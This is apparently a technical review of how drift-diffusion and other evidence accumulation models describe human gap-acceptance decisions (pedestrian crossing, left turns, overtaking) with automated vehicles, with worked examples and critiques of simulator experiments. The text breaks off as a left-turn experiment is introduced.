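# Modelling human road users' decisions in interactions with automated vehicles: pedestrian crossing, unprotected left turns and overtaking compared

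## Gap decisions in traffic and how evidence accumulation models describe them

Gap acceptance is the decision to go before an approaching vehicle arrives or to wait until it has passed. Pedestrians make this decision at the kerb. Drivers make it when turning across oncoming traffic without a signal to stop that traffic (an unprotected left turn in countries that drive on the right), and when overtaking on a two-lane road with a vehicle approaching in the opposite lane. In all three cases, the person has to judge whether there is enough time or space while both are shrinking.

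In evidence accumulation models, noisy evidence adds up over time until it reaches a level that triggers a response. Psychologists first developed these models for quick choices in the laboratory. Since 2014, researchers, many of them at the University of Leeds and Delft University of Technology, have used them to describe what people do in traffic, beginning with when drivers brake. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply the models to traffic. Eleven concern gap acceptance, the earliest from 2019. Of these, six study pedestrians, three study left turns and two study overtaking. The field is small, and 23 of the 28 publications share an author with the review.

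### Why an automated vehicle needs the timing as well as the choice

An automated vehicle drives without a human controlling its speed or steering. In mixed traffic it shares the road with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, and some path-planning programs already include a model of what those people will do next. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* that most research on these encounters has looked at cases where the human has the right of way and the vehicle must respond. Even when the automated vehicle has priority, it needs to predict what people will do, because an oncoming driver waiting to turn left may turn in front of it.

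Predicting whether a driver will go, but not when, leaves out important information. Suppose a car comes into view 80 m away, travelling at 14.5 m/s. If a waiting driver pulls out after 0.6 seconds, the car is still 71 m away. If the driver pulls out after 2 seconds, it is only 51 m away. The driver goes in both cases, but the approaching car has much less room to brake in the second.

A driver who has not moved after a second may have decided to wait or may still be deciding, and a change in the oncoming car's speed can influence the choice only if the driver is undecided. Overtaking leaves more time for this influence. *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2023) puts the typical overtaking decision at about 1 to 3 seconds, long enough for the oncoming vehicle to speed up or slow down before the driver commits. *In the driver's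 mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) suggests that automated vehicles could run evidence accumulation models in real time to anticipate overtaking manoeuvres.

### Distance, time-to-arrival and the combined gap

Time-to-arrival is the number of seconds until the approaching vehicle reaches the point of conflict if its speed does not change. For a pedestrian or a left-turning driver, it is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed, so a car 80 m away arrives in 5.5 seconds at 14.5 m/s and in 4.5 seconds at 17.8 m/s. In overtaking, the overtaking and oncoming vehicles move towards each other, so the relevant time is the time until they meet. If they are 240 m apart and will meet in 6 seconds, they are closing at 144 km/h, for example with the overtaking driver at 45 km/h and the oncoming car at 99 km/h.

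People do not seem to judge gaps by time alone. At the same time-to-arrival, a faster vehicle is farther away, and some studies find that pedestrians then cross more often, according to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026). In one study in the literature table of *Wait or cross?* (2026), people accepted shorter time gaps in front of faster vehicles, but in another, at a crossing in Kuala Lumpur, higher speeds made them less likely to accept a gap.

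*Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a TU Delft course text on traffic flow, gives a reason why distance should affect gap decisions. Drivers estimate distances fairly accurately but can hardly estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle. With an acceptable overtaking gap of around 20 seconds, an oncoming car travelling at 90 km/h is 500 m away when the driver has to decide. Drivers probably judge the distance, assume a normal speed for that road, and derive the time from the two.

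The left-turn and overtaking models therefore use a combined gap, which is time-to-arrival plus a weighted distance. The weight, b, converts metres into seconds. If b is 0.005, a distance of 100 m adds half a second to the combined gap.

### Critical gaps and logistic curves

Engineers were studying accepted gaps by the 1940s, because they need them to calculate how much traffic a junction can carry and how far along the road a driver must be able to see. In classical theory, each driver has a critical gap, rejecting any shorter gap and accepting any longer one. Nobody can observe the critical gap directly. In the TU Delft text's example, a driver rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19, which shows only that the critical gap is between 12 and 19 seconds.

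Researchers have to estimate it from many drivers at once. Fitzpatrick (1991), in *Gaps Accepted at Stop-Controlled Intersections*, filmed six junctions in Pennsylvania and compared several ways of doing so. One, due to Raff, takes the length at which the number of shorter gaps that drivers accepted equals the number of longer gaps that they rejected. Another fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability P of accepting a gap of X seconds:

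P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

The curve is S-shaped, and the coefficient β₁ sets how steeply acceptance rises with the gap. P equals one half where X equals −β₀/β₁. For five-axle trucks turning right at one of the junctions, Fitzpatrick estimated β₀ at −9.58 and β₁ at 1.12, which means half the drivers would accept a gap of about 8.5 seconds and 85% would accept one of about 10 seconds. Raff's method also gave 8.5 seconds. For car drivers, the 50% point was 6.5 seconds. These values depend on the situation as well as the driver. Fitzpatrick also lists a Nigerian study in which the mean critical gap was 21 seconds for drivers who had waited less than 5 seconds and about 5 seconds for those who had waited more than a minute.

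Logistic models can easily include other influences, such as age or vehicle type, and they can be accurate. One fitted to pedestrians, in *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021), predicted 92.35% of decisions correctly. But these models give only the probability that a person accepts a gap, not when they accept it. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) make this their main criticism of the older work, which they say deals with the outcome of a decision and the factors that affect it but leaves out the process.

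The benchmark used in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) converts an acceptance probability into predicted movements by adding two models, one trained only on people who went and the other only on people who waited, and mixing their outputs in proportion to the probability. The added models supply the timing. Mohammad and colleagues compared five families of gap acceptance model in 2023 and rated only the cognitive family, which includes evidence accumulation models, as directly handling both changing vehicle motion and response times. These ratings were conceptual judgements of what each family can represent and do not show which predicts best.

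### The drift-diffusion model

The commonest evidence accumulation model is the drift-diffusion model. It has a single running total, x, which stands for the balance of evidence between two responses. Positive values favour going and negative values favour waiting. From one moment to the next the total changes according to

dx = s(t) dt + dW

Here dt is a very short time and s(t) is the drift, the average rate and direction of change in the total at time t. The last term, dW, is noise, a random push up or down with an average of zero. Successive pushes are independent, so they partly cancel. With noise alone, the total would have a standard deviation of 1 after one second and 0.5 after a quarter of a second.

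Modellers set the noise to 1 by convention. Doubling the drift, the noise and the distances the total has to travel would leave every prediction the same, so they have to fix one quantity to set the scale. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) note in *Diffusion Decision Model* that this is usually the noise.

The decision ends when x reaches one of two decision boundaries, +B for going or −B for waiting. Setting the boundaries further apart makes decisions slower but less likely to be wrong because of noise. Some traffic models represent urgency by moving the boundaries inwards as the gap closes, though studies disagree on whether this improves the fit.

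The total need not start at zero. If it starts nearer to +B, the person needs less evidence to go than to wait, so they are more likely to go and they decide to go sooner. Ratcliff and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, the starting point shifts towards whichever answer the experimenter makes more frequent.

The time that x takes to reach a boundary is the decision time. People also need time to see the vehicle and to move a foot, and the model adds this as non-decision time, usually with some random variation. The sum is the response time, which runs from when the approaching vehicle becomes visible to the first observable sign of a decision, such as pressure on the accelerator. Outside an experiment, the start of the response time is often hard to determine because a vehicle usually comes into view gradually.

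What ties the model to traffic is the rule for the drift. In the left-turn and overtaking models it is

s(t) = a(TTA(t) + b·d(t) − critical gap)

where TTA(t) is the time-to-arrival and d(t) the distance at time t. The critical gap now has a more exact meaning than in the classical theory: it is the value of the combined gap at which the drift changes sign. Above it the evidence pushes towards going, and below it towards waiting. The parameter a sets how strongly the total responds. At a = 0 the gap has no influence and the decision is random.

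This rule differs from the standard laboratory model, in which the drift is constant. In a typical laboratory task, people watch a cloud of dots and judge whether some of them are moving left or right. The share of dots moving together does not change, so it is reasonable to assume a constant rate of evidence over the second or two the judgement takes. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula argue that a fixed rate cannot hold for left-turn decisions, because distance and time-to-arrival change substantially in the several hundred milliseconds a decision takes. If the drift varies with the gap, the model can also be applied, with no new parameters, to vehicles that brake or accelerate during the decision.

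### One boundary or two

A model with two boundaries predicts which response occurs and when. The left-turn and overtaking models use two boundaries because they treat waiting as a decision in its own right. A decision to wait is harder to time than a decision to go. In the left-turn experiment of Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, nothing in the recorded driving showed when a driver decided to wait, so they could measure response times only for drivers who went. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues later asked drivers to press a button as soon as they decided to wait. In overtaking, steering back into the lane can mark the decision to wait.

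Most of the pedestrian models have a single boundary and describe when a person steps off the kerb. The person waits until the accumulated evidence reaches that boundary. This suits a crossing where the vehicle may be giving way and the pedestrian will eventually cross. *Modeling Simple Driving Tasks with a One-Boundary Diffusion Model* (Ratcliff and Strayer, 2014) applied the same form to simulated driving. When the car ahead braked, participants had to either brake or steer around it, so only the speed of their response varied.

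The one-boundary model is mathematically simpler. If a constant drift points towards the boundary, the mean decision time is the distance to the boundary divided by the drift, so a total that has to climb 1 unit at 0.5 units per second takes 2 seconds on average. However, the start and boundary affect the result only through the distance between them, so a person who is inclined to go from the outset is indistinguishable in the model from one who needs less evidence.

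### A worked example: the left turn

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues published parameters for drivers turning left in front of an automated vehicle in a simulator. In their preferred version, a = 0.55, b = 0.005, the critical gap is 6.8 and the noise is 1. The boundaries stay fixed at ±1.3, and accumulated evidence starts at 0.87, which is 0.67 of the way from zero to the go boundary. Non-decision time averages 0.19 seconds.

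Suppose a car appears 80 m away with a time-to-arrival of 5.5 seconds. The distance adds 0.005 × 80 = 0.4, so the combined gap is 5.9. This is 0.9 below the critical gap, so the drift is 0.55 × (−0.9), or about −0.50. With a time-to-arrival of 4.5 seconds at the same distance, the combined gap is 4.9 and the drift is about −1.05. Both drifts are negative, so the evidence favours waiting in both cases.

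To turn a drift into a probability by hand, it helps to freeze it at its first value. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the exact formulas for a constant drift. With drift v, boundaries at ±B and starting point x₀, the chance of going is

P(go) = (1 − e^(−2v(B + x₀))) / (1 − e^(−4vB))

This comes to 7.58 / 12.12, or about 0.62, for the 5.5-second gap and about 0.40 for the 4.5-second gap. The table also gives the result for an unbiased start and the mean decision times, all calculated with the same formulas.

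| Car 80 m away, drift frozen at its first value | Time-to-arrival 5.5 s | Time-to-arrival 4.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gap | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Drift | −0.50 | −1.05 |
| Chance of going | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Chance of going if the total started at zero | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Mean decision time when going | 0.58 s | 0.39 s |
| Mean decision time when waiting | 1.98 s | 1.53 s |

More than half of these drivers would go at 5.5 seconds, although the evidence favours waiting, because the total starts at 0.87, which is only 0.43 below the go boundary but 2.17 above the wait boundary. From that starting point, 84% of drivers would go if the evidence favoured neither choice. In the first quarter of a second, the drift lowers the total by about 0.12, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is more than the distance to the go boundary. Many drivers therefore decide to go before the evidence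 has had much effect.

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues suggest that drivers started so close to going because the task predisposed them to it, since the instructions told them to turn left on every trial. This is plausible, but Bontje and colleagues warn that a better fit with a free starting point does not by itself demonstrate a prior tendency. The fit also used one set of parameter values for all participants and left out trials without a measured response time. Most of the omitted trials were decisions to go, so the fitted model probably understates how often these drivers turned. Because every car started 80 m away, the data can have only loosely constrained the weight of distance in the model.

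The engineers' logistic model is a special case of the accumulation model, with a frozen drift and no bias. Without a bias, the total starts at zero and the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + e^(−2vB)), which is a logistic curve in the combined gap with its 50% point at the critical gap. A bias moves the 50% point away from the critical gap. In this example the critical gap is 6.8, but with a frozen drift half the drivers would go at a time-to-arrival of about 5 seconds. So although 6.8 is close to Fitzpatrick's 6.5, the two studies do not necessarily agree.

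Response times help to distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices, which a logistic curve fitted to the choices cannot do. A driver with no bias and a weak drift of −0.15 would also go about 40% of the time. But that driver would take 1.7 seconds on average to decide either way, whereas the biased driver facing the 4.5-second gap decides to go after 0.39 seconds and to wait after 1.53.

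In the real model, the drift changes as the car approaches. The car that starts with a time-to-arrival of 5.5 seconds is 65 m away one second later, with 4.5 seconds left, and the drift has fallen from −0.50 to −1.08. After two seconds it is −1.67. If the accumulated evidence does not reach the go boundary early, the increasingly negative drift pushes it towards the wait boundary, so late decisions to go become rare and decisions to wait come sooner. The true chances of going are therefore lower than the 0.62 and 0.40 calculated with a fixed drift. If the car instead brakes at 4 m/s² during that first second, it slows to 10.5 m/s and is 67 m away, which raises the time-to-arrival to 6.4 seconds. The drift is then −0.04, close enough to zero that a driver who is still undecided could decide either to go or to wait.

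## Experiments on pedestrians deciding when to cross

A pedestrian who doesn't take an early chance to cross can still do so once the car has slowed, stopped or passed. Crossing times therefore spread over many seconds, whereas most left-turn decisions in the example above are over within about two seconds. A model of crossing times has to cover the car's whole approach.

### One accumulator or several

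Giles, Markkula and colleagues (2019), in *At the Zebra Crossing*, used virtual reality headsets to place 20 people at a virtual zebra crossing on a two-lane road. A car appeared when a participant turned their head to look for traffic, but participants did not know that their head movement triggered it. They had to press a button as soon as they felt safe to cross, either before or after the car passed. Pressing the button moved their viewpoint across the 5.85 m road at 1.31 m/s, so they crossed in about 4.5 seconds without walking.

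Each participant saw each of 16 approaches once. In six, the car drove at a constant 25 or 50 km/h and began 2.29, 4.58 or 6.87 seconds away. In eight, it began at the same speeds and times but braked at a constant rate and stopped 4 or 8 m short of the participant. In the other two, it slowed to 5 km/h and drove past.

Giles and colleagues wanted to find out how many separate decisions go into a crossing. A pedestrian at the kerb may want to know whether there is time to cross and whether the car is stopping. Markkula, Romano and Madigan (2018), in *Models of Human Decision-Making as Tools for Estimating and Optimizing Impacts*, had proposed a model with one accumulator for each question, both feeding a third that triggers the crossing. Giles and colleagues compared it with two simpler models. One has an accumulator for all the visual evidence and another for the action. The simplest has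 a single accumulator for everything, with a limit on how strongly the evidence can affect it.

All three designs use the car's time-to-arrival and its rate of change. If the car is at distance d, travelling at speed v and braking at a, then

rate of change of time-to-arrival = −1 + ad/v²

At a constant speed the rate is −1, because the car gets one second closer every second. If the car brakes just hard enough to stop exactly at the pedestrian, the rate is −0.5 throughout its approach. A rate above −0.5 means that the car will stop before reaching the pedestrian if it keeps braking equally hard, so in these designs it counts as evidence for crossing.

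The table shows how well each model fits the data. The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed crossing times are under each model, and values closer to zero are better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is −2 times the log-likelihood plus 2 for each free parameter, and lower values are better.

| Design | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for evidence, one for action | 7 | −953.7 | 1,921 |
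| The same, with separate noise for each accumulator | 9 | −874.2 | 1,766 |
| One for evidence, one for action | 6 | −871.9 | 1,756 |
| Single accumulator with limited input | 5 | −882.0 | 1,774 |

The ranking is not reliable. When Giles and colleagues gave the design with one evidence accumulator a separate noise level for each of its two units, its log-likelihood fell to −924.7. Extra freedom cannot worsen a model's best fit, so the search had failed to find the best values, and it may have failed for other designs too. However, a single accumulator with five parameters did reproduce the main patterns in the crossing times.

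When a car stops, its time-to-arrival becomes infinite. Without the limit on the input, the drift would also become infinite, and every simulated pedestrian still waiting would start crossing at the same instant, whereas real participants took varying amounts of time.

Giles and colleagues also reported three peaks in the crossing times for one of the cars that rolled past. Some people crossed early, some crossed when the car was moving very slowly, and a few waited until it had passed. This result is weak evidence, because a later analysis of the same experiment excluded both rolling approaches due to a programming error that had corrupted some of their data.

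### A drift equation with distance, slowing and a display

The later analysis is by Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*. They kept the single accumulator, added further cues, and calculated the distribution of crossing times numerically instead of estimating it from simulated crossings. The accumulated evidence for crossing, A, changes according to

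dA/dt = −αA(t) + s(t) + noise

The person crosses when A first exceeds the boundary. The term −αA is a leak that reduces the total in proportion to its size, so old evidence fades. At the fitted value, α = 1.84, half of any accumulated evidence is gone after 0.38 seconds. With a constant drift s, the leak makes the total level off at an average of s/α.

The drift depends on what Pekkanen and colleagues call the generalised time-to-arrival, G:

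G(t) = TTA(t) + β₁(d(t)/v₀ − TTA(t)) + β₂(r(t) + 1) + β₃H(t)

Here r is the rate of change of time-to-arrival, and v₀ is the speed at which the pedestrian expects cars to travel, fixed at 50 km/h. The distance term compares the time the car would need at the expected speed with the time it will actually need. With β₁ at 0.75, the time at the expected speed has three quarters of the weight in the estimate. A car 4.58 seconds away is therefore judged to be 4.58 seconds away if it is travelling at 50 km/h, but only 2.86 seconds away at 25 km/h. This is the combined gap in another form, with a distance weight b of about 0.22 seconds per metre, and it matches the suggestion in the TU Delft text that people judge the distance and assume a normal speed.

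The slowing term is zero for a car at constant speed, where r is −1, and grows as the car brakes to a stop. Its fitted weight, β₂, is 0.59. H is 1 while an external display is on and 0 otherwise, so a display adds the same amount, β₃, whatever the car is doing. Once the car has passed, the model sets G to infinity.

The last step limits the input:

s(t) = arctan(m(G(t) − threshold))

The threshold, fitted at 1.64 seconds, acts as a critical gap, and m, fitted at 0.59, sets how sharply the drift changes around it. The arctangent never exceeds 1.57, however large G becomes. This ceiling fixes the scale of the model, so the noise does not have to be set to 1, as it is in the left-turn model. The fitted noise is 0.64 and the boundary 0.84. Even on an empty road, the total levels off at an average of 1.57/1.84, or 0.85, barely above the boundary. Noise therefore strongly affects exactly when a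 person crosses, which is how the model spreads out the crossings after a car has stopped. The model has no separate non-decision time.

Adding only the distance term to a model based on time-to-arrival improved the log-likelihood by 3.1, and adding only the slowing term improved it by 4.4. Adding both improved it by 19.8, far more than the sum of the two separate gains.

The individual parameter values are less certain than the model's overall fit. Pekkanen and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all 20 people, and eight free parameters are a lot to estimate from a few hundred crossings. Several parameters can also compensate for one another. For example, the leak and the threshold had a correlation of 0.92. When the slowing term was removed, the best-fitting leak rose from 1.84 to 4.34 and the threshold fell from 1.64 to 0.23.

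### Why crossing times have two peaks

When a car gives way, some pedestrians cross while it is still far away, others cross when it has almost stopped, and few cross in between. This happens because the braking car's time-to-arrival, calculated from its current speed, first falls and then rises. It falls while the distance shrinks proportionally faster than the speed, and rises near the end because the speed drops to zero with a few metres left.

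One of the car's approaches in the experiment illustrates this. The car appears 63.6 m away at 50 km/h and brakes at 1.6 m/s², stopping 4 m from the pedestrian after 8.6 seconds. The table tracks the car through this approach, with the drift calculated from the fitted equation for the case without a display.

| Time since the car appeared | Speed | Distance | Time-to-arrival | Generalised time-to-arrival | Drift |
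|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 13.9 m/s | 64 m | 4.6 s | 4.9 s | 1.09 |
| 2 s | 10.7 m/s | 39 m | 3.7 s | 3.4 s | 0.79 |
| 4 s | 7.4 m/s | 21 m | 2.8 s | 2.2 s | 0.32 |
| 6 s | 4.2 m/s | 9 m | 2.2 s | 1.6 s | −0.03 |
| 7 s | 2.6 m/s | 6 m | 2.4 s | 1.8 s | 0.09 |
| 8 s | 0.9 m/s | 4 m | 4.5 s | 5.9 s | 1.19 |

At the start, a steady drift of 1.09 would bring the total evidence to an average of 0.59. Noise varies the total around that level with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so it can easily reach the boundary at 0.84, and many simulated pedestrians cross. By 6 seconds, the leak has removed most of the early evidence and the average is close to zero. The boundary is then about two and a half standard deviations away, so hardly anyone crosses. At 8 seconds, the drift is higher than it was at the start, and the pedestrians still waiting begin to cross.

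In this account, early crossers go because they judge the gap large enough, whether or not the driver means to give way. A pedestrian may therefore not respond for several seconds after a vehicle starts braking for them, even though they will eventually cross.

When the car brakes harder, the late crossings happen earlier. This may be because the car stops sooner, or because pedestrians notice the braking itself and take it as a sign that the driver is giving way. Pekkanen and colleagues argue for the second explanation because, without the slowing term, the model predicted later crossings than they observed.

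However, the result depends partly on the distance term. In the example at 8 seconds, the distance term takes 3.2 seconds off the time-to-arrival because the slow-moving car is only 4 m away, and the slowing term adds 4.6 back. Part of the slowing term's effect may therefore be to correct a distance term that works badly for cars that have nearly stopped. This would also help explain why each term improved the fit so little without the other. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reports a consistent finding. When cars gave way, people crossed earlier in front of those with a lower initial speed, whereas the distance term always counts low speed against crossing.

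Across the 14 approaches, the model's mean crossing times were off by an average of 0.22 seconds for cars at constant speed and 0.47 seconds for cars that stopped. Some simulated pedestrians crossed at short times-to-arrival, when almost no participants did. According to Bontje and colleagues, a broader interaction model that Markkula and colleagues published in 2023 also produces two peaks, but only in versions that include accumulation.

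The share of people in each peak depends on the situation. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), over 90% of participants crossed in front of a yielding vehicle once it had stopped or nearly stopped, so there was hardly any early peak. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) gives a reason to treat the peaks as different decisions. At night, early crossers set off sooner than in daylight but late crossers set off later, a difference that averaging the two groups would hide.

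### Headlight flashes as added evidence

Pekkanen and colleagues then tested the fitted model on a second experiment, in which people walked. The simulator was a room at the University of Leeds with a 9 by 4 m floor and images projected on its walls. Forty participants stood beside a single-lane road 3.5 m wide while two cars approached, and had to cross between them or not at all. The cars travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph, 2 to 5 seconds apart. In half of the trials, the second car began to brake 38.5 m from the participant and stopped 2.5 m away. For 20 participants, the second car also flashed its headlights three times in half of these trials, starting when it began to brake. Each person completed 144 trials.

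Pekkanen and colleagues kept most of the parameters from the headset experiment but left two free. These were the weight of the display, which could not be estimated from the headset data, and the moment at which a car counts as having passed. In the headset experiment, the model treated a car as having passed 0.14 seconds after it reached the participant. In the walking experiment, people often set off just before the first car had passed, presumably because the second was coming, and the fitted value moved to 0.33 seconds before arrival. Freeing this parameter alone improved the log-likelihood from −10,820 to −7,326, and freeing the display weight as well improved it by another 175.

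The test is therefore not a pure prediction, but it is still demanding, because the leak, the noise, the boundary and the weights on distance and slowing came from other people, who pressed a button beside a different road. With these values, the model predicted the overall share of people crossing between the cars quite well. For braking cars without flashes, its mean crossing times were off by 0.44 seconds, about the same as in the first experiment. It overestimated the effect of distance, most clearly when the cars were 3 seconds apart. Tian and colleagues later reused the fitted values unchanged to compare the model with other kinds of model.

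The display weight was 0.94, so flashing headlights had the same effect on the evidence as the car being 0.94 seconds further away. The flashes affect behaviour less when the generalised time-to-arrival is long, because the arctangent flattens out as the evidence for crossing nears its ceiling. They raise the drift from 0 to 0.51 at the threshold of 1.64 seconds, but only from 1.20 to 1.26 at 6 seconds.

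*Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022) found that flashing lights led participants to cross earlier at every speed when the cars were 2 seconds apart, but had no clear effect at any speed when they were 5 seconds apart. The timing of the signal explains some of this difference. At 25 mph, cars 2 seconds apart are about 22 m apart, so the second car was already braking and flashing when the first passed. Cars 5 seconds apart are about 56 m apart, so participants had roughly a second and a half after the first car passed to start crossing before the lights came on.

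The value of 0.94 is for this signal. Lee and colleagues also tested a band of pulsing cyan light around the windscreen on a separate group of 20 people. Headlight flashes brought crossings forward by an average of 1.1 seconds, and the light band by only 0.2. Participants noticed the flashes slightly sooner. They pressed a button to report them when the car was 31 m away, compared with 28 m for the light band, but this difference seems too small to explain the rest of the gap in crossing times. British road users commonly take flashed headlights to mean "go ahead", although the Highway Code does not give them that meaning. The light band had no meaning for participants until they had seen it in a block of trials. Pekkanen and colleagues left the light-band group out of their analysis because its effect was so much smaller.

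A fixed boost also leaves out learning. The advantage of the flashes shrank over the three blocks as participants began to cross sooner in front of braking cars without them. Lee and colleagues cite another simulator study, by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, in which people repeatedly saw a display that correctly signalled that a car was giving way. When the display then came on without the car slowing, about 35% of them walked into the road. Pekkanen's model could represent this only with a weight that grows with experience. Displays also do not have to signal that a vehicle will stop. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, a flashing icon on vehicles that did not yield slightly increased the share of people who crossed in front of them.

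### Timing the decision to wait

Unlike the experiments above, *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions* (Theisen, Schießl and colleagues, 2024) recorded when people decided not to cross. The 135 participants, aged 18 to 80, watched videos on their own computers, and the analysis included 130 of them. Each video showed a car approaching at a constant speed on a road with no crossing or traffic lights. Participants responded as fast as they could, pressing one key to cross in front of the car or another to wait. The car began 2 to 8 seconds away, in steps of one second, at 20, 40 or 60 km/h. Each participant saw all 21 combinations three times, and 7,777 trials remained after exclusions.

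Speed had a large effect at intermediate gaps. With the car 5 seconds away, people chose to cross 76% of the time when it was travelling at 60 km/h and 34% of the time when it was travelling at 20 km/h. They decided fastest, in about 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, when the car was 2 or 3 seconds away. They took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds when it was 5 or 6 seconds away and were quicker again when it was 7 or 8 seconds away. On average, decisions to wait took about as long as decisions to cross (1.13 and 1.11 seconds).

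Theisen and colleagues fitted seven models, all with two boundaries and no leak. In three of them, a formula ties the drift to time-to-arrival and speed, so a few parameters cover all 21 conditions. For the other four, they estimated each parameter separately for every condition, without assuming how the gap affects the decision. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in the table is similar to the AIC but penalizes each parameter more when there are many observations.

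| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift set by the starting gap, fixed boundaries | 6 | 0.070 | 9,780 | 9,822 |
| Drift follows the gap, fixed boundaries | 6 | 0.070 | 9,665 | 9,707 |
| Drift follows the gap, decreasing boundaries | 8 | 0.065 | 9,470 | 9,526 |
| Per condition: drift, boundaries, non-decision time | 63 | 0.062 | 10,868 | 11,306 |
| Per condition, plus a starting-point bias | 84 | 0.060 | 10,127 | 10,712 |
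| Per condition, plus variable non-decision time | 84 | 0.059 | 9,215 | 9,800 |
| Per condition, plus both | 105 | 0.057 | 8,811 | 9,542 |

The largest model has the lowest error and the lowest AIC, while the eight-parameter model has the lowest BIC. The two criteria differ only in how heavily they penalize extra parameters. Before any penalty, the largest model is ahead by 853 points, and it uses 97 more parameters. The AIC adds a penalty of 2 points for each, or 194 in all. With 7,777 trials, the BIC adds about 9 for each, or 869, which is just enough to reverse the order. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, although each person contributed about 60 of them, so the 16-point margin on the BIC should not be used to choose between the models. Theisen and colleagues conclude that a better formula can be found and that it should need far fewer than 105 parameters.

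The separate estimates give some idea of what such a formula should look like. The drift rose steadily with time-to-arrival, as in the existing formulas. The boundary was lowest at around 5 seconds and higher at shorter and longer times, whereas a decreasing boundary should be lowest when the car is closest. In the largest model, the boundary for the car at 40 km/h is 0.79 for a gap of 2 seconds, 0.59 for 5 seconds and 0.75 for 8 seconds. Taken literally, these estimates mean that people needed the least evidence at gaps of around 5 seconds, where the decision was hardest.

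Theisen and colleagues suggest that, as the car approaches, a person might need less and less evidence to wait but more and more to cross. Their software could not fit two boundaries that move differently. Bontje and colleagues note that a study of drivers at yellow lights, by Liu and colleagues, also found the lowest boundaries at intermediate times, so the pattern is not confined to one set of videos.

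The low boundary at 5 seconds may still be partly an artefact of the fitting, because the non-decision time was longest where the boundary was lowest. For the same car, non-decision time averages 1.01 seconds at the 5-second gap and 0.57 seconds at the 2-second gap. It is hard to see why noticing a car and pressing a key should take almost twice as long because the car is further away. More likely, the fit accounts for slow responses with a longer non-decision time, which then requires a lower boundary to keep the total response time right. In the simplest of the four separate models, where non-decision time cannot vary from trial to trial, it is 0.51 seconds at the 5-second gap and the boundary is 0.90. How far the boundary falls is therefore uncertain, but it is still lowest at 5 seconds in this model and in a further analysis that allowed for differences between people.

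The starting point raises a similar problem. In the largest model, it is close to neutral for cars at 20 km/h but favours crossing for many of the faster ones. A faster car is further away at the same time-to-arrival, so Theisen and colleagues propose that people see the distance at first glance, lean towards crossing or waiting, and then use time-to-arrival to decide. That would put the effect of distance in the starting point, whereas Pekkanen and colleagues put it in the drift.

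However, the estimates do not follow distance very closely. At 60 km/h the bias towards crossing is strong when the car starts 50 m away and absent when it starts 133 m away. In the model with a bias but no variation in non-decision time, the bias favours crossing for the nearest cars and waiting for the farthest, the opposite of what a first impression of distance should produce. Theisen and colleagues recommend a model that combines a starting point based on distance with a drift based on time-to-arrival, which would test the idea directly, but they did not fit one.

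### What the button and the simulator leave out

A wrong decision in these experiments had no physical consequences. In the video study, the screen went white as soon as someone pressed a key, and participants never learned whether they would have made it. Theisen and colleagues reply that people rarely chose to cross at the shortest gaps and that their average response time matches the 1.1 seconds in a walk-in simulator. This shows that different laboratory methods agree, but neither method exposed anyone to a moving car, so critical gaps at a real kerb could be longer.

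Pressing the button also committed participants to the whole crossing, because the headset then moved them across at a fixed speed and they could not hurry, stop or turn back. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* lists behaviour that pedestrian models need to cover beyond the first step. People slow down or pause as they approach the kerb, accept shorter gaps after a long wait, and sometimes start to cross and retreat. Once in the road, they may run or step back, and they may cross a multi-lane road one lane at a time. A pedestrian who can still step back may need less evidence to set off than one who cannot, and none of the models here can represent that.

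Forcing a choice may also change the decision. Theisen and colleagues think that people at a real kerb decide to wait, rather than remaining undecided until the car has gone. That is reasonable when the car keeps a constant speed, as it did in every video. When the car might brake, a pedestrian who waits may still cross in front of it. A model in which the decision ends at a boundary for waiting cannot produce that crossing unless it also allows people to change their minds.

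Participants were always alone and mostly faced one car or one gap between two cars. They began standing still, so the models do not cover pedestrians who reach the kerb at walking pace and cross without stopping. Lee and colleagues add that pedestrians influence one another, and that simulated headlights do not shine like real ones, which affects how far away a display is visible. Both of the main models also describe pooled behaviour rather than individual pedestrians. Later studies with brain recordings fitted each person separately, but a vehicle would have no such recordings of a stranger. It would have to rely on the variation between people, which neither Pekkanen's parameters nor the table of seven models provides.

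## Simulator experiments on drivers turning left across oncoming traffic

A driver waiting to turn left makes much the same judgement as a pedestrian at the kerb, but at longer distances and higher speeds. Two experiments at Delft University of Technology measured what drivers decided and how quickly. In the first, every oncoming car kept a constant speed. In the second, the oncoming vehicle was automated, had the right of way and often changed speed while the driver was deciding.

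### Nine gaps at constant speed

In the first experiment, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula seated 16 people, aged 22 to 34, at a 65-inch screen with a gaming steering wheel and pedals. The participants followed spoken directions through a virtual town, stopping at every junction. Each had to make 120 left turns. As the driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared across the junction, 90, 120 or 150 m away and 4, 5 or 6 seconds from arriving.

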